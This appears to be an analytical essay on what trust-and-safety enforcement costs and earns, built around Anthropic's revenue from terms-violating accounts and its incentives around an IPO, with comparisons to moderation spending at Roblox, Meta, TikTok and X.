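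Anthropic counts revenue as it provides a service, so a violator adds to sales until the company restricts or closes the account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects violators' share of sales to shrink. The company also warned investors that some violators may evade its safeguards or return through new accounts.

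According to Sostav, the violations counted in the 5–7% include unauthorised resale of access and use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as Russia, whose users faced mass blocking in October. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much Claude is used for crime. A programmer in Moscow who uses Claude to fix a website breaks the terms, but finding him requires payment and location checks rather than a reviewer who can recognise a threat.

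Barron's, in an article carried by Mint (2026), wrote that the violators probably included rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. That is plausible, but the three copying campaigns that Anthropic described in February can't account for much of the money, because they involved only about 16 million exchanges. Even at a dollar per exchange, a high price for an ordinary request, they would have brought in $16 million, or less than 1% of the lower estimate. Either rivals copied Claude far more than those campaigns did, or most of the money came from other violators. The November amendment added no detail on this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

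The money probably also came from a small minority of the accounts that Anthropic banned. If violators supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first half of the year, that was $0.8–1.1 billion, or $70–100 for each of the 11.4 million bans in that period. Many banned accounts must have been free ones. If nine in ten never paid anything, the others paid $700–1,000 each on average. (The comparison is loose, since Anthropic may have restricted some violators without banning them, or caught them later.)

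These sums depend heavily on how quickly Anthropic detects violators, who paid it about $6–9 million a day over the nine months. If new violators arrive at a steady rate and each spends steadily until Anthropic stops them, halving the average time to detection halves the revenue from them. The published share could still rise, because it covers only violators Anthropic has found, and a better detector would add customers who previously passed as legitimate.

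### What Anthropic loses and saves when violators leave

Anthropic's operating expenses include the wages and computing used to find violators, although outsiders cannot identify the amount. The revenue lost by removing violators is not recorded as an expense, but it makes sales lower than they would have been.

Experience also affects the two costs differently. An experienced team can spend less to find each violator, but if it finds more of them, the company loses more revenue. Better enforcement reduces both costs only when violators stop coming or are blocked before they pay.

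When a customer leaves, Anthropic also saves the cost of running the model for that customer. Computing cost it 57 cents per dollar of revenue over the nine months, but Sacra points out that this expense covers more than serving customers, so the saving on a typical customer is smaller. If half of the expense went on serving customers, the average saving would be about 28 cents per dollar of revenue. Losing all the violators would then have cost Anthropic $1.2–1.7 billion in the nine months, rather than the full $1.7–2.3 billion.

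However, the average may not apply to violators. The table shows how losing a customer who pays $100 would affect Anthropic under different assumptions. The last two rows use invented computing costs.

| Situation | Computing saved | Net effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The freed computers stand idle and Anthropic still pays for them | $0 | loses $100 |
| Anthropic saves the average cost of serving a customer | $28 | loses $72 |
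| Anthropic rents less capacity at twice the average cost | $57 | loses $43 |
| The customer resells a flat-rate subscription and uses $300 of computing | $300 | gains $200 |

The closest row depends largely on whether Anthropic has spare computing capacity. It must pay for much of its long-term capacity whether or not customers use it. But in the third quarter it was so short of capacity that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. In such a quarter, banning a reseller lets Anthropic rent less capacity or serve a legitimate customer who would otherwise have waited. If that customer pays the same price, Anthropic loses no revenue.

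When Anthropic bans a violator who bought access through a cloud company, it can also save the fee that company takes on the sales. According to a Reuters analysis carried by Business Standard, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of 2025 sales through their marketplaces.

Stricter enforcement is unlikely to explain Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts that growth at 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter. If violators accounted for 6% of revenue and Anthropic had removed all of them on August 1, with none returning, it would have lost roughly $700 million by the end of September. Without that loss, it would have grown by 53%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters, so even in this extreme case, enforcement would have had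 only a slightly larger effect than ordinary competition.

Still, $700 million is several times what 500 reviewers would cost in a year, so the company would gain more by delaying enforcement than by dismissing the whole team.

Investors may add to that temptation. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at a price that briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If the company's value were proportional to its revenue, violators' payments would have supported $100–140 billion of it. This estimate is too simple, because Anthropic had warned buyers about this revenue in its prospectus, but it shows why a finance department might take an interest in the timing of bans.

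As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, which gives its directors a legal reason to accept the loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless reads the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company and play down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The August and September crackdown is some evidence against this reading, at least on enforcement, because Anthropic tightened its controls and warned investors that it might lose money as a result, shortly before asking them to buy shares. Anthropic also had a commercial motive for the crackdown, because resellers undercut its prices and rivals copied its product.

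Other safety costs are equally hard to find in the accounts. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. The company mainly lost time rather than money. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that the company might have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense". Any such retraining would probably appear in the accounts as ordinary computing.

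### Roblox's combined expense line

Anthropic has published only a few years of accounts, and its business changed drastically in that time. Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, has a longer and more useful record. The table shows the "infrastructure and trust & safety" expense line from its annual reports for 2020–2024, with ratios calculated from the reported totals. Bookings are what users spent during the year, whereas revenue spreads that spending over the longer period that paying users typically stay.

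| Year | Expense, millions | Average daily users, millions | Expense per daily user | Share of revenue | Share of bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $264 | 32.6 | $8.10 | 29% | 14% |
| 2021 | $456 | 45.5 | $10.03 | 24% | 17% |
| 2022 | $689 | 56.0 | $12.31 | 31% | 24% |
| 2023 | $878 | 68.4 | $12.84 | 31% | 25% |
| 2024 | $915 | 82.9 | $11.04 | 25% | 21% |

Total expense rose every year. It grew 3.5-fold over the period while daily users grew 2.5-fold, so the cost per user ended 36% higher, even though it fell in 2024. These figures show no sign that the cost per user falls steadily with each doubling of use.

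Roblox's expense fell from 29% to 25% of revenue but rose from 14% to 21% of bookings, the amount users spent. Sales jumped during the pandemic, but much of that money counted as revenue only in later years. The expense therefore looked large against revenue in 2020 and smaller in 2021, even though it was growing faster than bookings.

The expense line also includes data centres, network costs and the staff who run them. After a three-day outage in October 2021, Roblox invested in backup capacity, which would have raised the total without better protecting children from abuse. Servers may well account for most of the expense.

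The fall in cost per user in 2024 could therefore reflect efficiency, reduced effort, or neither. Suppose safety made up a fifth of the expense in 2023, or $176 million. The 2024 expense of $915 million is consistent with flat spending on servers, in which case safety spending rose by 21% and stayed the same per user. It is also consistent with an 8% rise in spending on servers, in which case safety spending fell by 11%, and by 27% per user.

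This ambiguity has already caused a dispute. In October 2024 Hindenburg Research, a firm that profited when the shares of companies it criticised fell, accused Roblox of neglecting child safety. Its evidence included a 2% fall in this expense line in the second quarter of that year. Roblox rejected the report. The fall is weak evidence of neglect because the line also includes servers. Roblox could settle the question by publishing its safety costs separately.

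### Staff and spending at Meta, TikTok and X

Meta occasionally publishes separate figures for safety and security, in round numbers. In late 2017, after Russian interference in the previous year's US election, the company had about 10,000 people working on safety and security and promised to double that number within a year. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that the spending would reduce profits. By 2021 the number had reached 40,000. Safety and security staff had quadrupled while revenue almost tripled, so this work took a growing share of the company's resources, at least as measured by staff numbers.

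Meta's reported spending then stopped growing. The company said in 2021 that it would spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year. In January 2024 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that it had spent around $5 billion in the previous year and still had about 40,000 people on the work. If spending was exactly $5 billion in both years, it fell from 4.2% of revenue to 3.7%, and from $1.77 to $1.57 for each person who used one of Meta's apps daily. That fall of about 12% per person is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Spending could have risen or fallen, since both totals are imprecise and Meta decides what counts as safety and security.

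Some of that saving may have come from greater efficiency, since Meta's classifiers improved considerably. Its later changes are easier to interpret, because Zuckerberg acknowledged that they meant catching less of the harmful content. In January 2025 he announced that Meta would use its automated systems mainly to look for illegal content and the most serious violations, and would wait for users to report lesser ones.

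Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in early 2025 as in the previous quarter, along with small increases in bullying and graphic violence on Facebook. Fewer mistakes should mean fewer appeals, so the company probably saved money at several stages of moderation. It did so largely by choosing to moderate less, though some users whose harmless posts had been removed may have considered the change an improvement.

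In its first transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, in 2023, TikTok counted 6,125 people moderating content for the EU, or about 45 per million monthly users there. X, formerly Twitter, counted about 2,300 in its own report, or roughly 20 per million. TikTok's videos may take longer to judge than X's short texts, and a company can count moderators who also work for other regions, so the lower ratio does not necessarily mean that X was half as careful.

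Changes at one company over time are more revealing than differences between companies. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous report and reduced its coverage of EU languages from 11 to seven. The drop in language coverage shows that at least part of the cut was reduced effort, though better software might have replaced some of the moderators.

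TikTok's case is less clear. In August 2025 it put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk, and said it was moving work to other European offices and outside contractors while making more use of AI. It reported that automation already removed about 85% of the posts taken down for breaking its rules. Moving a job to a cheaper office lowers the cost per case even if nobody works faster. And the 85% covers only posts that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure how many harmful posts the software missed.

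### Private conversations and agents

Users give these platforms a good deal of free help by reporting abuse they see, such as a threat on Facebook or a sexual message on Roblox. When a fraudster asks Claude for help in a private conversation, no one else sees the request, and the fraudster has no reason to report it. An AI company therefore has to rely much more on its own software to find abuse, and cannot save money as Meta did by waiting for reports.

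A public post can also reach a large audience, which makes human review more worthwhile. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on a post and prevents 100,000 people from seeing it, the review takes 0.006 seconds per viewer. A ten-minute review of a private conversation usually concerns one user, though a crime planned there may have many victims. Social networks can also send the most popular posts to reviewers first. Chats have no comparable measure of reach, so the company has to judge the danger from the text and the account's history.

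AI companies have one large advantage over social networks, because their own product writes half of every conversation. Anthropic can train Claude to decline to write an insult, which Meta can't do with its users, and can block an answer before anybody reads it. Training and filters can therefore do part of the work that a social network pays moderators to do. Improving them won't help much with resale of access or use from unsupported countries, where Claude's answers may be entirely harmless.

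Agents make cost per user a poor measure for AI companies, though it is the most natural one for Roblox. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who paid by how much they used Claude, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If monitoring costs 2% of what such a customer pays, a customer whose spending rises from $100 to $900 costs $18 to monitor instead of $2, even though the number of customers and monitoring's share of revenue have not changed.

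If Anthropic had also halved its prices that year, the $900 would have paid for 18 times as much use as before. Monitoring that use at the old cost per token would have cost $36, or 4% of revenue.
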